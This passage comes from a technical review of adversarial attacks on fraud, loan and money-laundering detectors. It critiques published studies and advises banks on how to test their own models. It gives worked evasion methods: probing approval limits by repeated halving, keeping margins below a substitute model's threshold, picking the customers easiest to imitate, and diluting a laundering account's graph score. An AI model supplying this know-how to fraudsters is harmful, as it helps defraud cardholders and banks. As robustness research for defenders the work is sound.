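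A second stage reduces the number of changes. It gives each feature an importance score,

pᵢ = gᵢδᵢ / Rᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient, δᵢ is the change so far and Rᵢ is the feature's range. It restores the feature with the lowest score to its original value, keeps it there and runs the attack again, up to 30 times. This cut the number of altered features by as much as half.

Finally, a logic solver called Z3 repairs any record that breaks the mined rules. CaFA searches for the smallest number of features that Z3 must be free to change, starting with those that the fewest rules affect. The repair can undo the attack. On a phishing dataset, it raised the share of altered records that obeyed the rules from about 50% to 93%, but lowered the share that fooled the model from 94% to 63.5%.

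The table shows the percentage of records that both fooled a simple neural network and satisfied the mined rules. The third dataset contains census records, from which the model predicts income.

| Attack | Phishing | Bank marketing | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.3 | 4.9 | 3.5 |
| CPGD | 3.4 | 10.9 | 25.4 |
| MOEVA | 43.5 | 8.8 | 20.5 |
| CaFA with fewer changes | 58.5 | 27.3 | 32.4 |

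Ordinary PGD fooled the model every time, but almost all of the records it produced were impossible. CaFA did best on all three datasets and beat MOEVA on TabNet. However, the test somewhat favours CaFA, because it measures feasibility with the same mined rules CaFA uses for its repairs.

The researchers therefore also took 11 recent phishing pages that the model had detected and edited them by hand to match CaFA's instructions. For one page, they lengthened the web address by a character, removed a digit from it and added code that would never run. Up to about 55% of the edited pages evaded the model.

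Here, the attack did at least as well without the mined rules, as long as it changed few features. The software had missed some subtle rules, such as how the proportions of different kinds of links on a page limit one another, so some of the "repaired" records were still impossible to build.

For a bank, CaFA's most useful lesson is probably that attacks are more likely to be feasible when they change few features. Mining the rules would be harder, because the mining software slows down exponentially as the number of possible comparisons grows. The three datasets had only 10 to 13 features, and a fraud model with hundreds of inputs may have too many for the software to handle.

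### Comparing models, including foundation models

TabAttackBench is one of two benchmarks that try to make such tests comparable. It runs five attacks on four models and eleven datasets, and measures how often each attack succeeds and how noticeable its changes are: how far the record moves from the original, how many features change, whether the result is still typical of the data, and whether the attack alters features that normally vary little. TabAttackBench found that attacks tend to favour either success or subtlety. The subtlety scores matter less for card fraud, but the number of altered features is still a rough guide to the effort an attack takes.

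TabularBench, by Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, is closer to what a bank needs because its attacks must follow each dataset's rules. Its main attack is CAA, and all the neural networks it tested were vulnerable to some degree.

Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used TabularBench's models and three of its datasets to test a newer type of model, represented by TabPFN and TabICL. Both are transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, and their developers trained them in advance on large numbers of artificial tables. The user supplies labelled examples, called the context, together with the new records, and the model predicts the missing labels without further training.

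The table gives the percentage of bad loans, phishing addresses and hospital deaths that each model identified before and after CAA. STG is a neural network that learns which inputs to ignore.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 67.9 → 10.3 | 97.4 → 16.3 | 80.4 → 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 → 27.5 | 95.9 → 48.3 | 49.3 → 11.0 |
| TabNet | 67.5 → 0.3 | 93.4 → 9.1 | 79.7 → 5.5 |
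| STG | 66.0 → 52.6 | 93.3 → 56.9 | 77.6 → 63.6 |
| TabPFN (version 2) | 59.7 → 9.0 | 97.1 → 25.2 | 70.7 → 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 → 10.2 | 96.7 → 20.2 | 75.5 → 30.5 |

In tests by Djilani and colleagues, the two foundation models were significantly more vulnerable than STG, but XGBoost, which is closer to what many banks use, did about as badly as they did, and TabNet did much worse. The paper's conclusion that foundation models are significantly more vulnerable than specialised ones therefore holds for STG but not for XGBoost or TabNet. A bank that switched from boosted trees to a foundation model would probably not become much easier to evade, but it couldn't expect to become safer either.

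Fraud is particularly difficult for foundation models because the researchers could use at most 10,000 examples as context. At the fraud rate in *creditcard*, a random sample of that size would contain about 17 frauds, so a bank would have to deliberately include more. Two banks using the same version of a model without further training would also share all its parameters. Only the context would differ, so an attacker would need to learn much less to imitate either bank's model.

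As with any white-box test, these percentages don't estimate how many frauds would get through. The differences between models are more informative, but they still depend on how well the attack suits each model.

### When an attack fails for the wrong reason

CPGD failed on the loan data because its optimisation was weak. An attack can also fail because it is stopped too early. On the network traffic data, a model called RLN still caught 94% of botnet records after 100 generations of MOEVA, but fewer than 40% after 200 and none after 1,000. A tester who used only the standard 100 generations would have reported RLN as one of the most robust models in the study.

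Running an attack for more steps does not always make it more effective. Simonetto and colleagues saw little change when they gave CAPGD 100 steps instead of 10. It makes more sense to increase the number of steps until the result stops improving and then try another type of attack. For example, on the phishing data, TabICL still caught 82.9% of the addresses after CAPGD, but only 20.2% after MOEVA was also run on the addresses where CAPGD had failed.

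When scoring attacks, Simonetto and colleagues count an impossible record as one that the model classified correctly, so an attack with a faulty repair step makes the model look robust. Testers should therefore report separately how many attempts produced impossible records and how many produced valid records that still raised an alert.

Preprocessing can cause a more complete failure. Suppose the bank sorts amounts and ratios into bands before they reach the model, with one band for everything from €800 to €1,200. A small change to the €1,000 payment then has no effect on the score, so the gradient with respect to the amount is zero and PGD never moves. The test result would be that the payment can't evade the detector, although a fraudster could simply enter a much smaller amount. The tester can run a search such as MOEVA on the whole system, or replace the bands with a smooth curve when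 calculating the gradient and then check the result on the real system.

A few simple checks would catch many of these problems. The tester can count how many gradients are zero, and can confirm that an attack with no limit on its changes nearly always succeeds. They can also raise the limit gradually. Every record that is possible under a small limit is also possible under a larger one, so the model can't become more robust as the limit grows. Yet in one of Simonetto and colleagues' experiments on loans, a network caught 2.2% of bad loans when the limit was 1 and 7.1% when it was 5, because CAA searched the larger set of possible changes less effectively.

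## Testing through a substitute model

An outsider who can't run white-box attacks on the bank's own model can run them on an imitation. The attacker trains a substitute model, tests fraudulent payments on it, and sends the bank only those the substitute accepts as legitimate. This works if the attack transfers to the bank's detector. A bank can run the same test on itself to learn how much protection it gets from keeping its model secret.

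### Why attacks transfer

Models that learn from similar data tend to give similar scores, even if they calculate them in different ways. If large payments to new payees are often fraudulent, a random forest and a neural network will both learn to give them high scores. A payment that gets a low score from one model is therefore likely to get a low score from the other.

Suppose a fraudster has trained a substitute for the toy detector and ended up with slightly different weights:

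z̃ = −5.5 + 0.0018A + 0.45(A/M) + 0.7c + 1.4n

The fraudster wants to make the second payment of the day, to a new payee, from the account with a mean of €200. The substitute passes any amount below about €667, but the toy detector's limit is about €644, so a payment of €660 would evade the substitute and still raise an alert at the bank. If the fraudster leaves a margin and sends only payments with z̃ below −0.3, the limit falls to about €593. The toy detector passes that amount, which is about €51 less than the detector's actual limit.

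More generally, suppose the two scores differ by at most d on every payment the attacker considers:

|s̃(x) − s(x)| ≤ d

Suppose the substitute's score s̃(x) always differs from the real detector's score s(x) by at most d, and let τ be the real detector's alert threshold. Any payment with s̃(x) below τ − d then evades the real detector, because s(x) can be at most s̃(x) + d. The attacker doesn't know d and has to guess it. A wider margin below τ leads to fewer alerts but limits the attacker to fewer or smaller payments.

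Attacks transfer badly when they exploit a peculiarity of the substitute. If its trees split amounts at €620 and the bank's trees split them at €600, a payment of €610 may pass only the substitute. This may be why standard gradient attacks did poorly against a random forest when Carminati and colleagues tried them on bank transfers. The simple gradient attack described earlier fooled the forest only 16.1% of the time. A second attack, which changes the most influential inputs first, fooled the neural network it was built on 98.2% of the time, but the forest no more often than the simple attack did. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for very small changes, fooled the network 12% of the time and the forest 9.3%. Both models had learned from the same data with the same features, so similar training doesn't guarantee transfer.

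### Trying out bank transfers on a random forest

For their main experiments, Carminati and colleagues replaced gradients with a search over raw payments. They used two datasets from the same banking group, one with 548,833 transactions by 53,243 customers from January 2012 to August 2013, and the other with 470,801 transactions by 58,481 customers from October 2014 to February 2015. Neither contained known frauds, so the researchers worked with bank experts to add synthetic ones, about 1% of the total. These imitated attacks in which criminals steal a customer's password or take over a payment with malware on the customer's device.

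The simulated attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Train a random forest, which the paper calls an oracle, on whatever bank data the attacker has.
2. Read the victim's recent payments and choose an amount.
3. List promising times for the next payment. For each earlier payment, these are just after it and just after an hour, a day, a week or a month has passed since it.
4. Compute the features that each candidate payment would have, and score it with the oracle.
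5. Discard the candidates that the oracle flags and submit the rest.

The third step saves a lot of computation, because counts and totals change only when a payment enters or leaves a time window. If the victim's last payment was at noon on Monday, the 24-hour count drops just after noon on Tuesday, so there is little reason to try every minute in between.

The researchers trained six detectors on the newer data up to January and attacked them in February. Four were standard models: a random forest, a neural network, XGBoost and a logistic regression. The fifth was an active-learning system, which picks out unusual payments for analysts to label and trains a random forest on their answers. The sixth was Banksealer, which the bank was using. It compares payments with a profile of each customer.

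They also set up three scenarios, each with 1,600 planned frauds:

| Scenario | Victims | Payments per victim | Amount of each | Planned total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | €2,500 | €4 million |
| 2 | 160 | 10 | €10,000 | €16 million |
| 3 | 320 | 5 | €15,000 | €24 million |

The paper says the total amount is the same in all three scenarios, but it is six times larger in scenario 3 than in scenario 1. This partly explains why the attackers stole the most money in scenario 3.

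The researchers ranked transactions by score and treated the top 1% as alerts, which they considered a realistic monthly workload for a bank's staff. If February was an average month, that allowed about 940 alerts. In scenario 3, the black-box attacker submitted about 1,115 frauds, so even a perfect detector would have missed around 15% of them. Some of the evasion in this study therefore comes from the alert limit, not from weaknesses in the models.

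### Four measures of success

The study reports four measures. Let N be the number of victims, F the number of frauds planned for each, and K the amount of each fraud. For victim n, the attacker submits Xₙ frauds that the oracle passed, and Yₙ of these evade the detector. Then:

injection rate = (1/N) Σ Xₙ/F

evasion rate = (1/N) Σ Yₙ/Xₙ

money stolen = Σ Yₙ·K

The attack detection rate is the share of victims for whom the detector catches at least one fraud. (The paper's formula for it, Σ(Xₙ − Yₙ)/N, actually gives the average number of frauds caught per victim, which can be more than 1. The reported percentages fit the written definition.)

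Suppose the attacker plans 20 payments of €2,500 from one account, the oracle passes 12, and the detector misses 9 of those. The injection rate is 60%, the evasion rate is 75% and the attacker steals €22,500, but the attack still counts as detected.

The table shows the black-box results. The second column gives the percentage of synthetic frauds that each detector caught in validation, before any attack. The other columns give the evasion rate, followed by the attack detection rate.

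| Detector | Caught before attack | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 96.2% | 63% / 93% | 60% / 84% | 62% / 68% |
| Neural network | 86.7% | 85% / 44% | 89% / 27% | 88% / 22% |
| XGBoost | 93.6% | 80% / 69% | 84% / 49% | 87% / 26% |
| Logistic regression | 46.2% | 100% / 0% | 99% / 1% | 98% / 5% |
| Active learning | 89.7% | 54% / 100% | 71% / 83% | 84% / 36% |
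| Banksealer | 11.5% | 95% / 6% | 81% / 20% | 75% / 26% |

In scenario 1, 63% of submitted frauds evaded the random forest and all of them evaded the logistic regression. But the attack made a larger difference to the random forest, which had missed only about 4% of undisguised frauds, while the logistic regression had already missed more than half. Banksealer's 95% evasion rate is an even poorer measure of the attack's effect, because the system had already missed 88.5% of undisguised frauds. The researchers had kept the settings chosen by the bank's analysts, who mainly distrusted foreign transactions.

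The abstract gives evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but some results were lower. The active-learning system let through 54% in scenario 1, and only 45% when the attacker had the bank's training data. The evasion rate against the random forest also fell below 60% several times.

In scenario 1, the black-box attacker submitted 58.5% of the 1,600 planned frauds, or 936. If 63% of these had evaded the random forest, the attacker would have stolen about €1.47 million, but the paper reports €650,507. For the logistic regression, the same calculation gives €2.34 million, very close to the reported €2.33 million. The large gap appears only where there were many alerts, which would make sense if the researchers stopped counting an account's losses after its first alert. The paper doesn't say whether they did. A bank that repeats the study should decide in advance whether to count losses after an alert,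 since that choice could more than halve the reported loss.

The attack detection rate also depends on how many payments the attacker makes, because each payment is another chance to be caught. For the random forest, the rate fell from 93% in scenario 1 to 68% in scenario 3, but the attacker also submitted fewer payments per victim, about 12 in scenario 1 and 3.5 in scenario 3.

### Why extra knowledge helped so little

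Carminati and colleagues repeated the attack with the four levels of knowledge described earlier. These are the evasion rates against the random forest:

| Attacker | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 63% | 60% | 62% |
| Black-box with the bank's training data | 57% | 57% | 59% |
| Gray-box, with the bank's feature list | 65% | 52% | 65% |
| White-box | 100% | 100% | 100% |

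Partial knowledge probably added little because the black-box attacker already had most of the useful information. The attacker's old dataset came from the same bank, whose customers presumably behaved similarly two years later. The attacker's features also resembled the bank's, with counts, totals and averages over similar time windows. An attacker with data from a different bank might have gained more from the real feature list, but the researchers had no second bank to test this on.

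The comparison also isn't entirely fair because the attackers took different levels of risk. In scenario 2, the gray-box attacker submitted 60.5% of the planned frauds, while the black-box attacker submitted 49.6%. The gray-box attacker's evasion rate may be lower partly because its oracle let more frauds through. Fixing the injection rate for all attackers would separate the effects of knowledge and caution.

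The white-box attacker evades detection 100% of the time because it uses the bank's detector as the oracle, with a cautious threshold, and submits only payments that the detector passes. The injection rate, which is the share of planned frauds the attacker could submit, is more informative. In scenario 1, it was only 39.3% against the random forest but 99.5% against the logistic regression. The attacker stole €1.58 million against the random forest and €3.99 million against the logistic regression.

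Against the active-learning system in scenario 3, the black-box attacker stole €11.8 million and the white-box attacker €6.6 million, although the paper describes the white-box results as an upper bound. The white-box attacker submitted no payment that would have raised an alert, while the black-box attacker made up for the payments the system caught by submitting more. To find the worst case, a tester should let the white-box attacker maximize the money stolen and accept some alerts.

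### Transfer between card-fraud models

*Foe for Fraud* reports a much higher transfer rate of 94%, from a logistic regression to a random forest. The researchers trained both models on *creditcard*. They had full access to the logistic regression, which caught 92% of the test frauds. They used the fast gradient sign method, a one-step relative of PGD, to shift every input by 2.2 in the direction that lowered the fraud score. This reduced the share of frauds caught to 56%. They then gave the 36 successful examples to the random forest, which missed 34.

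With so few examples, the true rate could plausibly be between about 81% and 99%. The measured rate also covers only frauds that had already evaded the logistic regression. The test set contained just under 100 frauds, so the attack got only about a third of them past both models.

The paper suggests that the attack transferred because the two models shared their training data and so learned similar boundaries between fraud and legitimate payments. But the bank study's neural network and random forest also shared their training data, and the transfer rate was only 16.1%. The size of the changes is a more likely explanation. *Foe for Fraud* changed all 30 inputs at once, while the simple gradient attack in the bank study changed one input at a time and stopped once it had fooled the network. A larger change is more likely to fool a second model but less likely to match a payment someone could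 make. The *Foe for Fraud* experiment would be more convincing if it included random changes of the same size, to show whether the gradient mattered.

Another result suggests a problem with the attack itself. When the researchers increased the shift beyond 2.2, the logistic regression continued to catch 56% of frauds. This shouldn't happen, because a logistic regression adds up weighted inputs. Moving each input by ε in the right direction lowers the score by

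ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₘ|)

where w₁ to wₘ are the weights. A large enough shift should therefore get every fraud through. Something in the experiment, perhaps a limit on the values of the inputs, probably stopped the attack from working properly.

### Which customers are easiest to imitate

The bank study chose its victims at random, but an attacker with many compromised accounts could pick those where larger payments would escape detection. For example, the toy detector's limit for the second payment of the day to a new payee is about €242 if the account's mean is €50 and about €967 if the mean is €500.

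In *FRAUDability* (2023), Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues tried to predict which customers a detector protects badly. They used about 3.2 million purchases by 556,256 customers of an e-commerce platform. Their gray-box attacker knew the features and the kind of model the platform used, but not the model's parameters or training data. The attacker also had the purchase histories of up to 1,921 other customers on the platform.

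The attacker uses these histories to train a substitute, an autoencoder that reads ten purchases at a time and flags sequences it can't reconstruct accurately. The attacker then inserts fraudulent purchases into each known customer's history, records how much money gets past the substitute, and trains another model to predict that amount from a summary of the customer's habits. Finally, the attacker ranks new customers by the predicted amount and attacks the top 100.

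The detector under attack was a one-class support vector machine, which learns what normal purchases look like and flags everything else. The table shows the share of fraudulent purchases the detector missed and the average amount stolen per customer. The last column shows the best result from four types of prediction model, with data on 1,921 customers.

| How the attacker chose the purchases | Customers picked at random | Customers picked by score |
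|---|---|---|
| Random amount, time and type of item | 24.3%, €215 | 38.4%, €574 |
| Gradient attack that aims to delay detection | 92.8%, €2,532 | 98.9%, €3,196 |
| Gradient attack that aims for profit | 87.4%, €2,747 | 91.7%, €3,602 |

Picking customers by score raised the profit from random purchases by 166% and the profit from the most profitable attack by 31%. The abstract gives 54%, which matches neither figure. Choosing better purchases mattered far more than choosing better customers. But even with data on only 320 customers, an attacker who made random purchases could steal €541 per customer by selecting whom to target, compared with €215 without selection.

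The easiest customers to imitate tended to make larger purchases, wait longer between them and vary the amounts more. This is unsurprising, since a large purchase doesn't stand out when a customer's spending is irregular. The researchers kept only customers with at least 30 purchases, just over 1% of the total. Customers with short histories may be even harder to protect, because the detector has so little data on them.

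A bank can run the same analysis with its actual detector instead of a substitute, and then give the most exposed customers extra checks.

### Detectors that read payment histories

Some newer models process a customer's payments in order, much as a language model processes words, instead of using totals and averages chosen in advance. An attacker can try to change the prediction by adding payments to the sequence.

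In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Models for Financial Transaction Records*, Fursov, Morozov and colleagues (2021) tested this on data from three financial institutions. Two of their models predicted a customer's age group, one predicted whether the customer would leave, and one predicted whether the customer would fail to repay a loan. None was trained to detect fraud. Each payment was recorded as an amount, a time and a merchant category, such as drugstore.

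The researchers trained the target on 65% of the data and the attacker's substitute on the remaining 35%. One of their attacks adds a few random payments to the end of a transaction history, then uses the substitute's gradient to find which merchant categories would change the prediction most. Because there are no values between categories, the attack moves each one's numerical representation along the gradient and picks the nearest real category.

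The table shows the percentage of customers whose prediction stayed the same after this attack. The attack added six payments to each loan history, which had 268 payments on average, and four to each of the other histories. In the first column, the attacker had the target model itself. In the second, the target and the substitute were both GRUs, a type of network that reads a sequence step by step. In the third, the target was an LSTM, a similar network, and the substitute was a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns anywhere in the sequence.

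| Prediction | White-box | Same type of model | Different type of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group, first dataset | 0% | 47% | 30% |
| Age group, second dataset | 5% | 19% | 80% |
| Customer leaving | 35% | 46% | 43% |
| Loan default | 14% | 44% | 64% |

(The paper describes this measure as the share of customers still classified correctly, but its formula counts unchanged predictions.)

Fursov and colleagues conclude that attacks become much weaker when the substitute is a different type of model. This attack was weaker on two datasets, but it worked at least as well on the other two. The third column also has a different target, so we can't tell from the table how much of the change came from the substitute.

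In another test, the researchers added a single payment to histories in the first age dataset and varied the maximum amount from 300 to 100,000. The attack worked well at every maximum, with no clear trend, so the model apparently relied mainly on the merchant category. If so, an attacker could evade it cheaply with small purchases at the right kinds of shop.

But the added payments were easy to recognise. A separate model trained to spot this attack was right at least 99% of the time on all four datasets. The attack reused a few merchant categories, most of which didn't appear in the customer's history. When the researchers drew the added payments from a language model trained on real histories, the sequences looked more natural, but the detection model still recognised them at least 96% of the time.

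Timing makes the attack harder to use for fraud. A lender may assess a customer after any number of extra purchases, but a bank may score each payment as it arrives. The fraudster would have to make the small purchases before the large one, and each would add to the day's transaction count and give the cardholder another chance to notice. If the detector also reconsiders earlier payments, as the one in *FRAUDability* did, later purchases could help hide a fraud or draw attention to it.

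### Detectors that use the network of accounts

Banks also look for fraud and money laundering in the connections between accounts. A graph neural network treats each account as a node and each payment as a link, and calculates an account's score partly from its neighbours. An attacker can therefore lower the score without changing the fraudulent payment.

Suppose a simple network model averages an account's own suspicion score with the mean score of its neighbours, and raises an alert at 0.6 or more. A launderer's account has a score of 0.9 and one neighbour with a score of 0.7, so its combined score is 0.8. If the launderer links it to four ordinary accounts with scores of 0.1, the neighbours' mean falls to 0.22 and the combined score falls to 0.56, so the model raises no alert.

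The threat model should therefore specify which links the attacker can create. In *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), the attacker adds a new account and controls its features and links, but can't change existing accounts. One version of the attack links the new account to the ten best-connected legitimate accounts. Some of these links would be easy to create, since almost anyone can pay a large shop, but getting the shop to send money back would be harder. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of research on social networks, describes an even smaller attack, in which one carefully designed fake account is linked to another and both escape detection.

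#### Transfer between network models

Choi, Kim and Whang (2024), in *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, simulated groups of fraudsters who add several nodes to a network at once. Their attacker knows the whole network and some of the labels, and has a substitute model but not the target model. The attack, called MonTi, uses the gang's nodes and their surroundings to generate the features and links of all the new nodes together, aiming to make the substitute classify the gang as honest.

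The table shows the percentage of the gang's nodes that each of three specialised fraud detectors misclassified before and after the attack. The substitute model was a GCN, a basic graph neural network.

| Data | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48.0 → 88.4 | 55.6 → 89.4 | 21.7 → 41.3 |
| Fake reviews | 29.8 → 55.6 | 59.1 → 94.2 | 28.0 → 29.6 |
| Medical insurance claims | 16.4 → 18.6 | 16.2 → 19.8 | 15.7 → 27.3 |

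The attack transferred worst on the insurance claims, which are the closest of these datasets to payment fraud. It worked almost perfectly there when the target was also a GCN, raising the error rate from 27.7% to 99.5%. Someone who tested only the GCN would have greatly overestimated the threat to the specialised models. The attacker could also add relatively more nodes on the insurance data, up to about a fifth of the number in the gang and its immediate surroundings.

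The attack worked better for larger gangs. In the fake-news data, CARE-GNN's error rate rose from 48% to 59% for groups with at most ten nodes, including their neighbours, and from 55% to 99% for groups with more than 1,000. A large gang might not easily do the same to a bank, because an outsider rarely sees the whole payment network. Choi and colleagues also didn't check whether anyone could create the new nodes in reality. Their method keeps numerical features within the range found in the data, which is a much weaker condition.

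#### Rewiring money-laundering networks

*TransXion* (2026), a benchmark for detecting money laundering, uses changes closer to what launderers can do. A program starts with a realistic laundering pattern and can add intermediate accounts, merge similar accounts, split the money among more recipients, or adjust amounts and times. A previously trained detector scores each version, and the program favours changes that lower the score while keeping the scheme workable. The procedure is the same as in the bank study, but applied to a group of accounts instead of a single payment, and it assumes that the attacker can see the screening detector's scores.

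*Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis* (Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues, 2026) examined the white-box case. Earlier attacks on networks treated all payments between two accounts as one link, so they couldn't change one payment and leave the others alone. In the money-laundering data used in the paper, more than 91% of transactions were between pairs of accounts with several transactions.

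Their attack keeps each payment's sender and changes its recipient. Choosing recipients is a yes-or-no decision with no gradient, so the attack first replaces it with probabilities. Payment j has a probability pⱼ of going to a new recipient, and Qⱼᵢ is the probability that the new recipient is account i. During the search, the model treats the payment as if it were divided among the accounts:

- the original recipient gets a share of 1 − pⱼ
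- each possible new recipient i gets a share of pⱼQⱼᵢ

The attack adjusts these probabilities by gradient descent while keeping the sum of all pⱼ within a budget Δ, the number of payments it may redirect. It then draws several complete networks from the probabilities and keeps the one on which the detector has the lowest PR-AUC. It can also penalise changes in the number of loops that return money to its sender directly or through one other account, since a bank might monitor these counts.

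On both synthetic and realistic money-laundering data, Heijmans and colleagues found that this attack reduced PR-AUC substantially more than changes made without learning from the model. They assume what they describe as a worst case, in which the attacker knows the model, the whole network and all the labels, and can redirect any payment, including honest customers' payments.

The attack is also designed to make the detector wrong about everyone, while a launderer mainly wants to avoid alerts on their own transactions. PR-AUC can therefore fall because honest activity now looks suspicious, which does the launderer little good. A bank could adapt the test by allowing changes only to payments the launderers send, requiring the money to reach an account they control, and counting how many of their transactions still raise an alert.

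## Testing an attacker who learns from approvals and declines

An attacker without a good substitute model can still learn from the bank's approvals and declines. They submit a payment, see whether it goes through and adjust the next one, without needing the bank's data or a copy of its model. But on a live system every query puts a card at risk, so the number of queries an attack needs matters as much as its success rate.

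Suppose a fraudster wants to find the largest amount the toy detector will approve for a second payment of the day to a new payee. If every trial started from the same account history, they could search between €0 and €1,000 by repeatedly halving the range. A payment of €500 would pass, €750 would be declined, and €625 would pass. After ten queries, the range would be about €1 wide and contain the true limit of €644.

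On a real account, this search gives the wrong limit because the approved €500 payment makes the next one the third of the day, with a limit of only €467. Even if the bank doesn't block the card, it declines €750, €625 and every later trial, so the search settles on €500. The fraudster could use a new card for each trial, but the limit would then vary with each account's mean payment. It is about €414 for a mean of €100 and about €967 for a mean of €500.

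### Learning from scores or from decisions

*HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes score-based attacks, in which the attacker sees the model's probabilities, from decision-based attacks, in which the attacker sees only the final label. Card thieves nearly always see only the decision, while a bank can run both kinds of attack against its own detector. The four best-known methods all come from image research.

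*ZOO* (2017) describes a score-based attack that estimates the gradient by trial. To find the slope for input i, the attacker queries the model slightly above and slightly below the current value:

slopeᵢ ≈ ( s(x + h·eᵢ) − s(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here h is a small step and eᵢ changes only input i. For the €1,000 payment, scores at €1,001 and €999 give the toy detector's slope of 0.0045 per euro. A full gradient takes two queries per input, or 1,074 for the 537 inputs that Zeng and colleagues derive from IEEE-CIS. ZOO saves queries by updating only some inputs at a time. For decision trees, the estimated slope is zero unless h is large enough to cross a threshold.

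Square Attack (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also uses scores but estimates no gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of pixels by the largest permitted amount and keeps the change if the score improves. Each trial takes one query. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it needed between a third and just over half as many queries as an earlier attack. Payments have no neighbouring pixels, so a tester would have to change random groups of fields instead.

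Boundary Attack, described in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), needs only the model's decisions. It starts from an input that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the one the attacker wants. A fraudster could start from a small payment that the bank accepts and move towards the €1,000 payment. At each step, the attacker takes a random sidestep and then a small move towards the goal, and keeps the result only if the model still gets it wrong. The attack adjusts the size of the sidesteps so that about half of them succeed.

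Boundary Attack throws away its failed trials, while HopSkipJump also learns from them. Once at the boundary between acceptance and rejection, it submits B small random changes, u₁ to u_B, and averages them:

g = (1/B) Σ φ(x + δu_b)·u_b

φ is 1 if the changed input evades the model and −1 if it doesn't, and δ is the size of the change. The average g points roughly towards the side that evades. The attack takes a step in that direction, then uses repeated halving to return to the boundary at a point closer to the original. *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, describes tests on handwritten digits in which HopSkipJump did better than Boundary Attack with the same number of queries.

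In published image experiments, query-efficient score-based attacks often need hundreds of queries per picture, while decision-based attacks need thousands or tens of thousands. Chen and colleagues considered Boundary Attack impractical for real-world use because it needs so many queries. They also pointed out that an online service may limit queries or treat many similar ones as fraud. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute when they wrote, whereas most card thieves probably have fewer than 100 queries in total.

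*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) reports success rates above 90% on tabular data using only the model's decisions and a small number of queries per record, far fewer than in earlier work. But its attack ranks the features by SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. Calculating these usually means running the model many times and seeing its scores, so an outsider would need more access or a substitute. The last stage also tries to move features back towards their original values, with up to K queries for each, so 537 features could take 537 queries even if K is 1.

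### Adapting the attacks to imbalanced data

Cartella and colleagues took three of these attacks, ZOO, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, from a standard software library and ran them against an XGBoost model trained on the German loans dataset. The model had correctly rejected 82 risky loan applications in the test set, which the researchers treated as frauds. At first, none of the attacks got any of the 82 accepted.

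The problem was the threshold. The library assumed that an application passes when its risk score is below 0.5, but the researchers had set the model's threshold at 0.192 to catch more of the risky loans. An application with a score of 0.275 therefore counted as a success before the attack had changed anything. Once the attacks used the real threshold, all three succeeded every time. ZOO also needed a new loss,

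loss = max(s(x) − τ, −ν)

where s(x) is the risk score, τ is the threshold and ν is a safety margin. With ν at zero, the loss stops falling as soon as the application passes.

Many of the altered applications were still impossible. Cartella and colleagues therefore rounded whole numbers, removed negative values where they made no sense, and allowed only one value per category. They held four of the 20 fields constant, including age and credit history, and assumed that investigators would check ten fields.

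To steer the attacks away from those ten fields, they multiplied each change by a weight. With v for the field's importance to the model, and α and β as adjustable constants, the weight is

- α + βv for a field that investigators check
- β(1 − v) for a field they don't check

With α and β both at 0.5, changing an important field (v = 0.8) has a weight of 0.9 if investigators check that field and 0.1 if they don't.

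The table shows how many values were impossible before the corrections, and how many checked fields each attack altered across all 82 applications.

| Attack | Impossible values before correction | Checked fields altered, ordinary distance | With weights | With weights and fixed fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 47.6% | 592 | 214 | 228 |
| HopSkipJump | 87.0% | 554 | 465 | 418 |
| ZOO | 1.6% | 159 | 133 | 153 |

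The choice of attack mattered more than the weights. Without weighting, ZOO altered about two checked fields per application, fewer than either of the other attacks altered with weighting. In one case, it changed only the status of the applicant's checking account, which lowered the risk score from 0.275 to 0.127. It is doubtful that an applicant could make this change, because a lender may be able to verify the account.

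The perfect success rate is less alarming than it sounds, because the attacks could change 16 of the 20 fields by any amount, and Cartella and colleagues report neither a limit on queries nor a count of them. The result shows that someone with free access to the model could overturn all 82 rejections, but not how many attempts an outsider would need.

Their test on a working fraud detection system is more informative, although they disclose almost nothing about the system. They used a substitute model to create 44 altered fraudulent transactions, then submitted them to the real system. It gave 35 of them a lower risk score than the originals and accepted six (13.6%) without human review. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 6% and 27%. The researchers planned to try a lower target score on the substitute, which would leave more room for differences between the two models.

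### Fraud as a one-step decision

Lunghi and colleagues argue that attacks from image research are poorly suited to card fraud. These attacks assume that the attacker knows every feature, and they use about the same number of queries for every input, however much the attacker has already learned. *FRAUD-RLA* instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the rewards. The program uses what it learned from one card when it attacks the next.

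Each attempt is a separate decision problem with one step:

1. The attacker observes x_k, the fields that are known but fixed, such as details of the card.
2. A small neural network turns x_k into a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the fields the attacker controls.
3. The attacker draws those fields, x_c, from a normal distribution with that mean and covariance.
4. The detector combines them with x_k and the unknown fields x_u, then accepts or blocks the payment.
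5. The reward is 1 if the payment passes and 0 if it doesn't.

The covariance lets the program learn combinations, for instance that large amounts are more likely to be approved at expensive shops. It starts with no data on genuine payments, so its first attempts are guesses.

The program learns through proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method. A second network predicts the reward V for each observation, and the difference G = reward − V measures how much better the attempt went than expected. Let ρ be the probability of the same action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO then adjusts the first network to maximise the average of

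min( ρG, clip(ρ, 1 − κ, 1 + κ)·G )

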